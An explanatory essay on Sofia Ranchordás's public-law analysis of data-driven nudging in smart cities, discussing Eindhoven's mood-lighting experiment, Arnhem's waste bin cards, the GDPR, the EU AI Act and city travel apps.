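# Sofia Ranchordás on smart cities, nudging and public law

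## Who Sofia Ranchordás is and what she means by a nudging city

Sofia Ranchordás is a scholar of public law, the law on public authorities and their relation to citizens. She studies what happens to citizens' rights when cities use sensors, data and algorithms to run services and influence behaviour. In her main article on the subject, *Nudging citizens through technology in smart cities* (2019), she argues that a city may use data to steer its residents only if the steering has wide agreement, democratic backing, closer public scrutiny and feedback from the groups with a stake in it. The steering should also pass privacy and security assessments. She concluded that the examples in use at the time tended to create "spaces of constant surveillance" rather than trust.

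### Career and writings

Born in Porto in 1985, Ranchordás earned a double doctorate at Tilburg and Antwerp in 2014 and then worked at Yale and Leiden, according to the biography on IE University's *Sofia Ranchordás* page. She was at the University of Groningen when the nudging article came out online in March 2019 and in print in 2020. She was still there in July 2022, when the Dutch Research Council gave her €800,000 to study vulnerability in the digital administrative state, according to the university's *Vidi grant for reseach into vulnerability in the digital administrative state* (2022).

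She now holds the chair in administrative law at Tilburg Law School, with a part-time professorship at Luiss Guido Carli in Rome. Tilburg University's *Sofia Ranchordás* profile gives both posts, and a Leiden University (2026) page from May still lists both affiliations. Her writings on smart cities up to 2024 include:

- 2018: *Cities as Corporations*, a post on the University of Oxford's law blog about the private companies behind city technology.
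- 2018: *Data-Driven Regulation and Governance in Smart Cities*, a handbook chapter with Abram Klop.
- 2018: *Citizens as Consumers in the Data Economy*, in a journal of European consumer law.
- 2019: the nudging article.
- 2020: *The New City Regulators*, with Catalina Goanta, on clashes between the values of digital platforms and those of local communities.
- 2022: *Smart Cities, Artificial Intelligence and Public Law*, on why public law, which mostly reacts to harm, suits predictive systems badly.
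- 2023: *Soft Law in City Regulation and Governance*, on non-binding instruments such as ethics charters and technical standards.
- 2024: a second edition of the chapter with Klop.

Her newest related work is about regions rather than cities. In January 2026 she lectured on how Swedish regions' AI strategies portray citizens, based on research with Ellinor Blom Lussi of Lund University. She found that citizens barely appear in these strategies, even though the welfare model is built around them. Leiden University's *Professor Sofia Ranchordás examines citizenship and datafication in AI governance* (2026) summarises the talk.

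### The smart city, and two ways of treating its residents

Ranchordás acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of a smart city. She defines it as an urban centre whose local institutions use technologies such as big data, artificial intelligence and the Internet of Things (networked sensors and devices) to make the city more innovative and to improve its citizens' inclusion, participation and well-being.

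Because the definition includes a city's aims, a city that bought the same sensors merely to cut costs would not, strictly speaking, count as smart. The definition also lets her criticize a city that calls itself smart but leaves its residents out. By 2022 she was more skeptical of what smart cities promise. In that year's paper she presents the smart city as a "corporate narrative" that inevitably excludes thousands of people who do not fit its picture of a smart citizen.

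In practice, the technology mostly links records that an ordinary city keeps in separate offices, such as water and housing data, if it collects them consistently at all. A smart city then looks for correlations between them.

Ranchordás distinguishes two roles for residents in such a system, a contrast she credits to the researcher Igor Calzada. In what she calls the institutional approach, residents are passive data subjects. Sensors count them as they walk or drive past, and the counts keep the city's devices running. In the experimental approach, residents help to manage shared urban goods and to design projects. *(Smart) Citizens from Data Providers to Decision-Makers* (Calzada, 2018) draws on twenty interviews to study Barcelona's move from the conventional smart city towards an "experimental city". Residents can also take part in a more modest way, by using a smartphone app to report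 local problems and make suggestions.

Ranchordás is not entirely consistent about nudging. Early in the article she describes it as compatible with the experimental approach, because both assume that citizens make informed decisions. Later she objects that nudges treat citizens as passive subjects prone to inertia and bias, and that the city usually picks the goal without asking them. The later view is better supported, because a resident who receives a well-aimed prompt has made a choice but has had no part in deciding its purpose.

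### What counts as a nudge

The term "nudge" comes from *Nudge* (2008), by the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein. They begin with choice architecture, the way options are arranged and presented to people. Some arrangement is unavoidable. A cafeteria, for example, has to put some dish at the front. A nudge is any feature of that arrangement that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing people's economic incentives. It must also be, in their words, "easy and cheap to avoid".

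The standard example of a nudge is placing healthy food at eye level. Congiu and Moscati (2022), in *A Review of Nudges*, explain that this works because the order and position of dishes strongly affect what people pick, which standard economic theory rules out. The less healthy dishes stay on sale. Ranchordás also gives the examples of reminders to join a pension plan and forms that list the most sensible option first.

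A nudge leaves people's options open and doesn't penalise or charge those who ignore it. Speed limits are therefore not nudges, because drivers who ignore them face a penalty. Neither are sugar taxes, which cost buyers money, or caps on the size of soft drinks, which remove an option. Ranchordás points out that the taxes and caps may rest on the same psychology as nudges.

This definition is looser than it looks. Philippe Mongin and Mikaël Cozic pass on an unkind counterexample from earlier critics: electroshock therapy leaves a person's economic incentives untouched, so it would satisfy that half of the test. Mongin and Cozic (2018), in *Rethinking nudge*, think that Thaler and Sunstein ran three ideas together:

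1. Nudge 1 interferes as little as possible with the conditions of choice.
2. Nudge 2 uses failures of rationality as a tool.
3. Nudge 3 tries to reduce the harm that such failures do to people's welfare.

Ranchordás adopts these as three types and sorts them by legal risk. Larger traffic signs, or extra lamps along a cycle path to encourage cycling, belong to type 1 and may raise no legal difficulty. Types 2 and 3 trouble her. The rest of the article makes clear that she worries about type 2 because such nudges exploit people's habit of acting without reflection and tend to work better when people do not notice them. She gives no separate reason for type 3, and does not return to the numbering when she discusses the legal problems. Perhaps she worries that an authority trying to soften people's mistakes must first decide which of their choices are mistakes.

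Mongin and Cozic treat these three as properties, none of which implies another. A single measure can have all of them or just one, so a lawyer cannot determine its risk by assigning it to a single category.

### What data adds

Older nudges relied on research findings or on policymakers' experience. For example, because most people stick with the default, some governments register everyone as an organ donor and let people opt out. The whole population gets the same nudge. A data-driven nudge, by contrast, is one that an authority designs or adjusts using data about individuals or, more commonly, as Ranchordás notes, about crowds.

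Her example of an ordinary energy letter shows how this works. Residents of Sacramento, Sheffield and Johannesburg, among other cities, have received letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The process begins with a sensor, here a smart electricity meter, which sends its readings automatically and gives the sender of the letter a detailed, current record of each home's energy use. Software then compares those readings with readings from nearby homes and looks for a pattern. It might find that one household uses a fifth more than the homes around it.

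The sender next predicts that the household will probably cut back if it learns of the gap. In the simplest version of the letter, this prediction comes from behavioural research, not the household's own data. Ranchordás summarises that research as showing that other people's choices shape our preferences and that we like to outdo our neighbours. A sender with more data could also use similar homes' reactions to earlier letters to estimate which wording would work on this one. The last step is to adjust the message and post it. The following months' meter readings show whether use fell, and the sender can revise the next letter accordingly.

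When software runs that loop at high speed, the result is what the legal scholar Karen Yeung named a hypernudge, a nudge that algorithms keep adjusting using large amounts of data. *Hypernudge* (Yeung, 2016) focuses on systems that guide a person's decision rather than make it for them. These systems find correlations that nobody would otherwise see and use them to shape the information in front of the person choosing. A quarterly letter works in a similar way, but is slower and cruder. A hypernudge can also adjust the surroundings instead of a message, as with the street lights in Eindhoven that respond to the predicted mood of passers-by.

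How well these nudges work is less certain than the word "predictably" in the definition suggests. Ranchordás says only that the energy letters could be effective, and she warns that cities seldom evaluate such policies. She also cites research by Rivers, Shenstone-Harris and Young (2017) on nudges to reduce waste, such as encouraging reusable bags. These nudges influenced people who were already inclined towards the desired behaviour but had little effect on others, and they appeared to work better in wealthier households than in poorer ones. If energy letters follow the same pattern, they will have the least effect on poor households in precarious housing.

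The letter also shows a gap in the three types. Mongin and Cozic discuss a similar message, which tells reluctant taxpayers that most people in their area pay their taxes. It works better than a message about what taxes fund, but they doubt that this shows a failure of rationality, since the taxpayer may simply read it as a warning. The energy letter could be similar, since a household that learns that similar homes use less has learned something useful and can reasonably act on it. On that reading the letter is not a nudge 2, and it would raise few concerns under Ranchordás's classification. Yet the letter may be based on a record detailed enough to show when the family gets up and when it goes on holiday. The three types cover how a message affects its reader but not what data the sender had to collect to write it, and the legal problems with a data-driven nudge often begin with that collection.

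### What an authority owes the people it nudges

Public law consists mainly of constitutional and administrative law, which Ranchordas (2024) describes as "inseparable partners". Its principles exist because governments and citizens are unequal. Many of those that govern daily administration are known as principles of good administration. Under them, an authority should be impartial and open, act proportionately, give reasons and decide within a reasonable time. In her current project at Tilburg University, Ranchordás aims to rethink how to interpret these principles when the administration is automated. Five basic demands matter most for nudges, and the energy letter is a convenient example for testing them.

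An authority needs a legal power to do what it does. In Ranchordás's view, this applies to nudges too, because persuasion by the state is also a use of public power. Officials tend to regard nudges as soft policy within their ordinary discretion, since nudges command nothing. But she argues that a nudge that leaves no real freedom of choice amounts to a rule, which the city may have no authority to make. The energy letter does leave people free to choose, because anyone can throw it away. Whether the sender has the power to use the meter readings for this purpose is a separate and harder question.

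The power must also serve a public purpose, such as saving energy. Finding customers for an insulation company would not qualify, even if the letter were identical.

Proportionality means that a measure should suit its aim and intrude no more than the aim requires. A city needs only an annual total to tell a household that it uses more than its neighbours, so it would struggle to justify collecting half-hourly readings for that purpose.

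The letter is fairly open, since recipients know they have received it and can read the comparison it makes. Many nudges are less open, and here Ranchordás makes a concession that fits poorly with the rest of her case. She writes that officials must act openly even when they nudge, but that the transparency required of them should not endanger the nudge's effectiveness. If a nudge works only while people are unaware of it, officials cannot fully meet both demands.

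Finally, people need a way to contest the authority's actions. A family of six might receive a letter comparing it with a street of people living alone. Ranchordás insists that individuals should have a fair chance to resist, ignore or reject a nudge. The family can ignore the letter, but that won't correct the comparison or remove the label of heavy user from the sender's files. The usual remedy in administrative law is to challenge a decision, and a letter that orders nothing may not count as one.

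## Eindhoven's street lights: may a city steer people without telling them?

On Stratumseind, a street of pubs in the centre of Eindhoven, the city tried to calm visitors with coloured light without telling them. People who receive an energy letter, by contrast, know that somebody is trying to influence them. Ranchordás treats the street as a leading example of a data-driven nudge. She calls it a success in her abstract, but explains in the rest of the article why such a success should worry us.

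### What the city installed

Stratumseind is a street about 300 metres long that draws some 20,000 mostly young visitors every weekend. *Voeten in de aarde* (Karstens, Kool and van Est, 2020), a study of four Eindhoven projects for the Rathenau Institute, which researches the digital society, reports that the street used to have around 800 incidents a year, about fifteen a weekend. In 2013 the municipality turned it into a "living lab", an experiment in a real setting, with the police, pub owners, companies and Eindhoven University of Technology as partners.

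Ranchordás describes Wi-Fi trackers, cameras, microphones that can detect aggression, street lights that change to calm people, and a plan to spread relaxing scents. The project team combined the sensor readings with data on the weather, social media posts, litter and how much beer breweries delivered. One program sorted sounds into categories such as breaking glass and cries for help. Another used how a group walked and the noise it made to predict a fight two or three seconds before it began. By 2019 the sound detection system caught every fight, but it also raised the alarm over stag and hen parties.

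Most of this equipment was for alerting people. Too much noise at an event triggered a text message to bar owners, and the team planned to send warnings of aggression to police officers on the street. Only the lights and scents were meant to change how visitors felt. They came from De-escalate, a research project that ended in December 2017 and also tested calming light in a psychiatric care facility, according to TU/e's *DE-ESCALATE*. University research had found that orange light and the smell of oranges were the most calming.

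The project leader, Tinus Kanters, explained the idea to Karstens and colleagues with arithmetic. Of 10,000 people on the street, perhaps 1,000 feel unsafe, 100 of those think about fighting and 10 hit someone. If better light and scent cut the 1,000 to 500, only 5 will hit someone. This is true only if the people whom the light cheers up are as likely to be violent as everyone else. The city would also be trying to change the mood of all 10,000 people to stop five of them from hitting someone.

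The lighting was also less automatic than Ranchordás suggests. She writes that sensors adjusted the lamps to the predicted mood of pedestrians, which would make them a hypernudge. But Antal Haans, the psychologist responsible for the light research, says in *Light psychology in the wild*, an article in the university's news outlet Cursor, that the team programmed the colours in advance or changed them from a control room in the old courthouse. In 2019, the link between data analysis and targeted interventions was not yet daily practice, though it was about to be.

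### Did the lights reduce violence?

According to Ranchordás's abstract, Eindhoven used light sensors to "successfully reduce nightlife crime and disturbance". She gives no figures, and the available evidence doesn't support the claim.

Karstens and colleagues report that university research showed fewer fights than some years earlier and that visitors seemed to feel safer, but they found no proof that the technology was responsible. Visitor numbers had also fallen while the pubs' takings held steady, which may mean that a smaller and better-off crowd had replaced the old one. The living lab had no numerical targets, and apparently nobody evaluated it thoroughly. The head of Sorama, the company that supplied the sound cameras, was among those asking for measurable goals.

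The closest thing to a test of the lights was Indre Kalinauskaite's doctoral thesis, *Atmosphere ON / aggression OFF* (2018), on how to measure the atmosphere of a nightlife area. According to Cursor's *Home Stretch*, she spent several nights a week on the street for two six-month periods. She found that specific behaviours and visitors' questionnaires were poor measures of atmosphere, and that a fixed list of subjective questions for observers worked better. The observers gave answers that agreed with one another and correctly predicted when most trouble occurred, at around one in the morning.

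In a follow-up experiment, the researchers varied the colour of the lamps and found that reported mood was better under slightly warmer light. Kalinauskaite admitted that this was not rock-solid evidence, and it concerns atmosphere rather than violence. Observers on the street can also see the colour of the lamps, so their expectations may have influenced their ratings.

Haans attributes the lack of crime results to having too few incidents for sound statistics. A rough calculation supports him for small effects, but not for the halving that Kanters hoped for. If incidents vary only by chance around fifteen a weekend, a researcher would need about 105 weekends with the calming light and 105 without it, or about four years in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% drop. A halving should have shown up within a few weekends of each, or somewhat more once the researcher allowed for weather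 and festivals.

*'Living laboratories'* (2018), a *Guardian* article by Saskia Naafs, called the lights a "failed experiment" a year before Ranchordás's article came out. Sergio Figueiredo and Justin Agyin write in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that the city abandoned the lights after a few months because it could not establish an effect on behaviour. "Failed" may be too harsh, since the study was too small to find a modest benefit, but the evidence supports "successfully" even less.

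### The argument against hidden steering

Ranchordás's objection does not depend on this one street, so it could hold even if the lights had little effect. Her argument has four steps.

Ranchordás starts from the view that persuasion by the state is a use of public power. She then argues that nudges often escape the checks that apply to regulation. A city normally needs a legal basis and a public decision to ban something, but officials, a behavioural team or a hired company can design a nudge without either.

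Third, Ranchordás draws on the philosopher Luc Bovens's point that nudges work better unnoticed, which would give officials a reason to keep quiet about them. She compares nudging to political propaganda because both aim to move people in a direction someone else has chosen. Finally, she argues that a nudge without a real choice amounts to a rule.

The first two steps fit Stratumseind well. Dutch law requires the municipal council to authorise cameras for public order, and Eindhoven's council had given the mayor that power. The law had no equivalent provision for microphones, so the city took advice from Tilburg University and applied the camera safeguards to the microphones too. Karstens and colleagues found the law on nudging much less settled and recommended new rules.

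The last step does not fit the street lights well. Warm light does not stop anyone from shouting, leaving or ordering another beer, so it is hard to see what rule the city has made. But visitors cannot avoid the light. Researchers in an ordinary laboratory would have explained the experiment and let people refuse, whereas people could refuse this one only by staying away from Stratumseind. That is hard to reconcile with the definition of a nudge as something easy to avoid with little sacrifice, since avoiding the lights means giving up a night out with friends.

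A better objection is that the lights are manipulative. Ranchordás says that a nudge is manipulative if it distorts a person's decision-making, and that people will not see it as manipulation if they have consented. If the lights work at all, they affect the mood in which people make decisions, rather than giving them a fact to consider as the energy letter does, and nobody on the street had consented to this.

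An official might reply that every street needs some kind of lighting, and that all lighting affects mood. This is partly right, since a council that openly chooses warm lamps to make a street pleasant has done nothing sinister. But the reply also undermines the case for the living lab. If slightly warmer light improves the atmosphere, the city can install warmer lamps and leave them on, without microphones or Wi-Fi trackers. Proportionality favours the less intrusive method unless constant adjustment works better, and Eindhoven never showed that it did.

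### Sunstein's defence

Ranchordás reports the view of Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, that nudging may be ethically required when promoting welfare is a government's main priority. If a city can prevent broken jaws by changing its street lights, leaving the old ones in place is also a choice, and people get hurt as a result.

She answers that not every nudge promotes welfare in this sense. Some serve whatever goal is fashionable at the time. Others benefit people other than the person nudged, as when an organ donation default helps those who receive the organs. Even a nudge that promotes welfare should leave people a fair chance to resist it.

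This reply is less effective against the Stratumseind lights than against a nudge towards healthy eating, because preventing violence protects third parties. It is hardly an objection that a nudge benefits someone else when that person would otherwise have been attacked. The urban sociologist Sabrina Huizenga, in Leiden-Delft-Erasmus' *Residents happily participate if the data is useful to them*, acknowledges that some people find such unconscious influence morally problematic, but thinks a government may consider it in some circumstances.

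Her point about a fair opportunity to resist is stronger, because most visitors were never going to hit anyone and had no way to opt out. Karstens and colleagues suggest that the European Court of Human Rights would find the threat too small to justify so large an intrusion. They rely on *Colon v. the Netherlands* (2012), about a zone in Amsterdam where the police could search anyone. The case helps visitors get a hearing, because the court accepted that a man who wanted to walk in the zone could count as a victim of an interference with his private life. But it does not suggest that they would win, because the court rejected his complaint on the ground that the searches were justified in the interest of public safety.

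In Amsterdam, however, the authorities had evidence that the searches were helping to reduce violent crime. Sunstein's argument needs similar evidence, because a duty to nudge for the sake of welfare exists only where the nudge improves welfare. Nobody had shown that Eindhoven's lights did so.

### How powerful are nudges?

Ranchordás warns that data-driven nudges can be "scarily systematic" and leave little room for choice, but she also acknowledges that they may not produce lasting change. Large reviews of ordinary nudges support her doubt about lasting change more than her warning.

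In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos examined 126 randomised trials by two large American nudge units, covering 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the unit wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication of striking results, made worse by small samples.

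The same problem affects *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues, which combined more than 200 studies and found a small to medium average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected those data for publication bias, in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), the estimate fell to 0.04, close to zero. A few nudges can work well even when the average effect is this small, and defaults often do better than reminders. Still, a city that expects a large effect from a new nudge will probably be disappointed.

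Small effects can matter to a government. A gain of 1.4 percentage points among a million people is 14,000 people, which may be well worth the cost of sending letters. It is harder to justify a street full of sensors for a gain that small. The reviews also mostly cover nudges that were the same for everyone or only lightly tailored, so they cannot rule out that a system with detailed personal data will one day steer people much more effectively. Ranchordás's fear is therefore reasonable as a forecast, though the evidence from Stratumseind doesn't support it.

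The waste study that Ranchordás cites examined a five-cent levy on plastic bags in Toronto and found an effect mainly on people already inclined to change. By the test she applies to sugar taxes, a charge is not a nudge, although five cents is so little that the reminder may have mattered more than the money. If calming light follows the same pattern, it will relax people who were already relaxed and have the least effect on the ten who came to fight. Kanters's arithmetic would then be wrong, because halving the number of uneasy visitors would not halve the number of punches.

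### Would telling people spoil the effect?

Ranchordás's concession that openness should not cost a nudge its effect may be unnecessary, because experiments suggest that some nudges survive disclosure.

George Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Warning: You are about to be nudged* (2015), asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had a preselected answer. The researchers told some participants about this beforehand and others afterwards, and let the second group revise their choices. The default still influenced participants' choices. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found a similar effect in *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?* (2018). A default raised contributions to climate protection even when participants knew its likely influence and its purpose.

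Both experiments tested defaults, which work partly because accepting them is easy, and a warning doesn't change that. Light may work differently. Knowing why a lamp is orange might not change its effect, or it might irritate a drunk visitor enough to cancel it. Eindhoven could have tested this by putting up an explanatory sign on some weekends and not on others.

The city's sign at the entrance to the street showed only a camera, with nothing about the other sensors or the attempts to influence visitors. Karstens and colleagues report that visitors showed little interest in privacy, and few people used a demonstration room that the team had opened. But people did react to the scent, asking whether the spray was safe to breathe or might harm sensitive skin. Their earlier silence about the lights is therefore weak evidence of consent, since many may not have known there was anything to object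 to.

If disclosing a nudge does destroy its effect, that is a reason to doubt the nudge. Ranchordás follows Karen Yeung in arguing that the need for full disclosure depends on the nudge's purpose, the rights at stake and the consequences of disclosing it. For a permanent installation in a public street, the city should at least post a notice that it uses light to influence mood, though officials would not have to announce each change of colour.

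### Her conditions, applied to the street

Stratumseind meets some of Ranchordás's conditions in part: agreement with democratic backing, public scrutiny, feedback, and privacy and security assessments.

Police, residents, pub owners and breweries all agreed that something had to change, but that didn't mean they had agreed to mood lighting, and visitors had hardly any say. According to CLICKNL's *City Lab Eindhoven*, the project had a sounding board of around 40 people, which Kanters himself called "far too little". Ranchordás suggests seeking democratic consensus in a body such as the city council. That would help, but a council answers to residents, and many people on a nightlife street may live elsewhere.

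The public could scrutinise some parts of the project but not others. The city's policy was to publish sensor data in aggregated form, and residents could check noise levels live. Complaints about noise then fell, which suggests that openness can build trust. However, Karstens and colleagues point out that the noise limit may have been too high. Eindhoven also started a public register of sensors, but according to Figueiredo and Agyin, no company or institution had completed an entry a year later. Without a proper evaluation, the public could not judge whether the lights were worth having.

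The project did best on privacy and security. The team turned people on camera into dots, limited how long sound data stayed in the system and looked for ways to slow down hackers. These precautions protect data, but a lamp can influence a crowd without identifying anyone in it. Maša Galič argues in *Surveillance, privacy and public space in the Stratumseind Living Lab* (2019) that an adequate response has to go beyond data protection law. Ranchordás's list has the same gap as the project's precautions, since a city could pass both assessments without anyone asking whether it should alter people's moods. The list therefore needs an assessment of the influence itself, including evidence that it works.

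By these standards, Eindhoven could defend a short, public trial of the lights, with a notice at each end of the street and a date for deciding whether to continue, but not running them indefinitely without telling people.

### Would the AI Act ban it?

The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of artificial intelligence, and these bans have applied since February 2025, long after the light experiment. The ban closest to Ranchordás's concerns, Article 5(1)(a), covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if all its other elements are also present, and the lights would not meet several of them.

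The lamps would first have to be part of an AI system. If a member of staff changes the colour from a control room, no AI system is involved, but software that picks the colour from predictions about the crowd would probably count as one. It is also debatable whether the act covers the technique. People can see orange light, so it is not subliminal in the ordinary sense, but the act's preamble extends the idea of manipulation to techniques whose influence people do not consciously notice or cannot resist, and mood lighting might qualify.

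Next, the system must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision. The aim alone is enough, so a city could not defend itself by showing that its lights don't work. It could argue, though, that calmer people make better decisions. The distortion must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

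The case against the lights fails here because their purpose is to prevent injuries and nothing suggests that warm light causes any. A pub that used similar software to keep drunk customers drinking would be much more likely to fall under the ban. The act's separate ban on systems that infer emotions does not help visitors either, since it covers only workplaces and schools. Ranchordás objects to a loss of autonomy, which can occur without further harm, but Article 5(1)(a) does not ban a system for that loss alone. A visitor challenging the lights would have to rely on the right to private life and on ordinary administrative law.

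## Waste bins and travel apps: consent, reused data and private companies

Visitors who disliked the lights on Stratumseind could drink somewhere else, but residents can't avoid having to throw out their rubbish. In her 2018 post *Cities as Corporations?*, Ranchordás asks what residents should do when every waste bin in the city opens only with a personal card linked to their address. If they refuse to share their data, they have nowhere to put their rubbish bags.

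### Why refusal is no real choice

Ranchordás points out that someone who doesn't want a smartcard to record her bus journeys can walk, but a household has no good substitute for its waste bin. People may therefore consent only because they fear losing the service, and such consent is weak evidence that they accept the data collection. Ranchordás concludes that it is unwise to think of citizens using public services as "consumers with alternatives".

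In the nudging article, Ranchordás also objects to treating citizens as consumers. This objection would hold even if the city offered a second set of bins, because citizens' rights and duties, unlike what consumers get, don't depend on what they choose or can pay for. She also fears that a city with customers will start to manage their demand, sending personal messages to make people use a service more or less instead of fitting the service to their needs. She wrote a separate article on this theme, *Citizens as Consumers in the Data Economy*.

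Her point about the missing alternative is the stronger of the two. A city has good reasons to want less rubbish, so managing demand becomes objectionable mainly when messages replace a service that people need. The law also takes account of people who could go elsewhere. In *Uitspraak 202203874/1/A3* (2026), the Raad van State, the highest Dutch court for most administrative disputes, ordered the data protection authority to decide again about a cinema that made customers pay by card, though a cinema is much easier to do without than a bin.

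### The bin cards of Arnhem

Arnhem, where the cinema is, also has a real version of the bin in her example. From mid-2014 the city's underground containers opened only with a card linked to an address. A resident complained in 2016 that he could no longer throw away his rubbish anonymously. The data protection authority found in May 2017 that the city was breaking the law, and that summer it issued an order with penalties of up to €50,000, according to Computable's *AP legt Arnhem voorlopige dwangsom op* (2017).

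PONT Data&Privacy's *Is pass system waste containers necessary processing of data?* (2021) explains that the authority allowed the city to issue cards and use them to open containers, but found no legal basis for storing the data in the system afterwards. Arnhem then changed the design. The card reader now compared the chip's code with a list, opened the container and immediately replaced the code with a generic number, 9999. It kept that number, the time and some technical details about the container.

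The authority lifted its order. The resident, still dissatisfied, went to court and lost in the Council of State on 30 June 2021.

The case never depended on anyone's consent. Arnhem relied on its public task, the statutory duty to collect household waste. Residents could not refuse, as Ranchordás had feared, but one of them complained to a regulator and got the city to stop keeping a record of each household's visits to the bin.

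### From lorry routes to a letter on the doormat

Suppose a city does keep the full record of card number, container and time. It first uses the record to plan its lorries' routes, as Ranchordás says Barcelona, New York and Sydney do with data from their bins. After a few months, the same record shows how often each household throws something away. An official who wants less waste can sort it by address and send the households that use the bins most often a neighbour comparison like the one in the energy letter. The city needs no new sensor for this, and residents may not notice the new use of their data until they receive the comparison.

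Ranchordás objects that agreeing to data collection for rubbish services does not mean agreeing to the use of that data to influence you. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, offers several ways to test that objection.

The duty of transparency requires the city to tell residents what it will use their data for, including any new purpose, before it starts. Ranchordás infers that covert nudges could rarely comply. This goes a little too far, because the city need not explain the psychology behind each letter. A sentence in a privacy notice about "encouraging waste separation" might satisfy the regulation even if hardly anyone reads it.

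Purpose limitation, the rule against reusing data for an incompatible purpose, looks more promising for her. When neither consent nor a specific law covers the new use, the city has to consider how closely the two purposes are related, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for residents and the safeguards. A court could reasonably decide either way. A letter about waste is fairly close to waste collection, and its consequences are mild, but residents had to supply the data to get rid of their rubbish, and the letter singles them out.

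A city can avoid much of this difficulty by planning ahead. Gemeente Zutphen's (2025) privacy policy requires the city to set concrete purposes before it processes any data. Arnhem named three purposes: keeping out businesses and people from other towns, choosing collection routes, and finding neighbourhoods that needed education about separating waste. The Council of State found them sufficiently well defined. The third already uses bin data to change behaviour. Purpose limitation is therefore a weaker barrier to nudging than Ranchordás's example suggests, because it restrains a city less if the city planned to nudge from the start.

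Minimisation, the rule that a city may process only the data it needs, is a stronger limit. Ranchordás asks whether it should rule out collecting data for nudging altogether, or allow it only for nudges that bring significant improvements. She leaves the question open, but Arnhem's redesign suggests an answer. Planning lorry routes requires a count for each container and a leaflet campaign requires a total for each neighbourhood, while only the personal letter requires an address. To justify keeping addresses, the city would have to show that letters work appreciably better than leaflets, which would be difficult because most nudges have small effects.

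The last test is the legal basis. Zwenne (2024) notes that the law behind a public task need not be an act of parliament, but it must be clear, precise and foreseeable, and the processing must be proportionate. The Council of State accepted as a sufficient basis the general duty in the Dutch Environmental Management Act, which covers preventing waste and collecting it separately. It rejected the alternatives of open containers, cards without an address and bags with a surcharge because they would not achieve the city's aims. It also counted in the system's favour that it handled identifiable data only briefly. A city that kept each household's record for a year to write letters could not rely on that point.

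### When the nudge becomes a bill

Arnhem later began to charge by use. Under Gemeente Arnhem's *Verordening op de heffing en de invordering van afvalstoffenheffing Arnhem 2021* (2020), the local ordinance on the waste levy, each time someone unlocks a shared container with a card counts as one use. The resident, Jonker (2020), told the Council of State in *aanvulling motivering hoger beroep opheffing last onder dwangsom inzake Arnhemse adresgebonden afvalpas* that charging by use changed the purpose of the data processing.

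He had a point, because a city cannot bill a household for opening a container without recording whose card opened it, unless the cards carry prepaid credit. The 9999 number had removed that information. But the regulator had already suggested in 2017 that charging by use might provide the missing legal basis.

Like a sugar tax, this charge is not a nudge. It puts more pressure on a household than a friendly letter does, but it may be easier to defend in law because billing needs household data, while persuasion can often be done with less. The municipal council also had to adopt the charge in a public ordinance. The comparison supports Ranchordás's complaint that nudges often lack such democratic checks.

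### What is left of the argument from consent

In the nudging article, Ranchordás writes as if consent were the normal basis for a city's data collection, and she wants citizens to be able to withdraw their consent. She treats tasks in the public interest as a limit on both public and private bodies. Under the GDPR, such tasks are one of six legal bases for processing personal data, and companies mostly use the others.

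In *The privatised city* (2021), Astrid Voorwinden treats consent as invalid when a public authority controls the data, because the authority is so much more powerful than the citizen. She wrote the article, which corrects Ranchordás on this point, as a doctoral researcher under Ranchordás's supervision. The GDPR's preamble is slightly less absolute, since it describes free consent as unlikely in such cases and takes the circumstances into account, but the result for a waste bin is the same. Ranchordás herself gave the best reason for this in 2018, when she explained why nobody can really refuse.

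Ranchordás's argument does not depend on consent, because the duties of transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation apply whatever the legal basis. If a city relies on its public task, residents can also object to the processing of their data, and the city must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. Arnhem could probably show such grounds for checking a card at the container, but it would struggle to do so for a letter comparing one household with the next. Residents could then refuse this nudge and still use the container, which is close to the "fair opportunity to resist" that Ranchordás demands and more useful than a consent form.

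### Three ways to change how people travel

Consent makes more sense for a travel app, because people can drive or cycle without one. Ranchordás describes two apps and an email scheme.

| City | What the scheme does | Reward | Nudge in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Scores drivers on speed, acceleration, braking, cornering and phone use | Weekly prizes for the safest driver | The score is; the prizes are doubtful |
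| Enschede | Suggests other cycling routes and encourages people to leave the car at home | Benefits such as a free bicycle check-up | Doubtful, because of the reward |
| Durham, North Carolina | Emails people a personal map of ways to travel from home to work | None | Yes |

Ranchordás says that Enschede's app may not be a nudge in the strict sense, because users get a material reward. She doesn't raise the same doubt about Boston's prizes. But a free bicycle check or a small chance of a weekly prize may be too minor to count as a significant economic incentive. The rewards matter more for privacy than for whether the apps are nudges, because an app that rewards people for cycling has to establish who cycled. It must therefore follow individuals even if the city only wants to know how busy its cycle paths are.

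Durham's emailed maps are the clearest nudge, because they add information and people can delete the email. But the sender has to know where each person lives and works. The city ran the scheme with large companies and other employers, and some employees may find a suggestion harder to ignore when their employer is involved.

Ranchordás offers little evidence that these schemes work. In the abstract of the nudging article, she credits real-time feedback in Boston with greater road safety, but she gives no accident figures. Drivers who volunteer for a safety contest are also likely to be more careful than others, so a good average score among them would be weak evidence that the feedback made them safer.

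*For a consent-based and transparent data management in cities*, a policy paper from the city network Cities for Digital Rights, favours consent for personalised services because it respects people's autonomy over their data. That is plausible for an optional app if users know who receives the data. According to Ranchordás, people in Enschede and elsewhere rarely realise that the data belong to a private company, such as Mobidot. Strictly speaking, nobody owns personal data under the GDPR, but users can give informed consent only if they know who decides why and how their data are processed.

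### Can a city recognise people it has not named?

Ranchordás accepts that much city data concerns crowds or air quality and raises few privacy problems. She worries that someone can identify individuals in poorly anonymised data. She also mentions sensors in Enschede that can register how often individuals visit the city and where they go.

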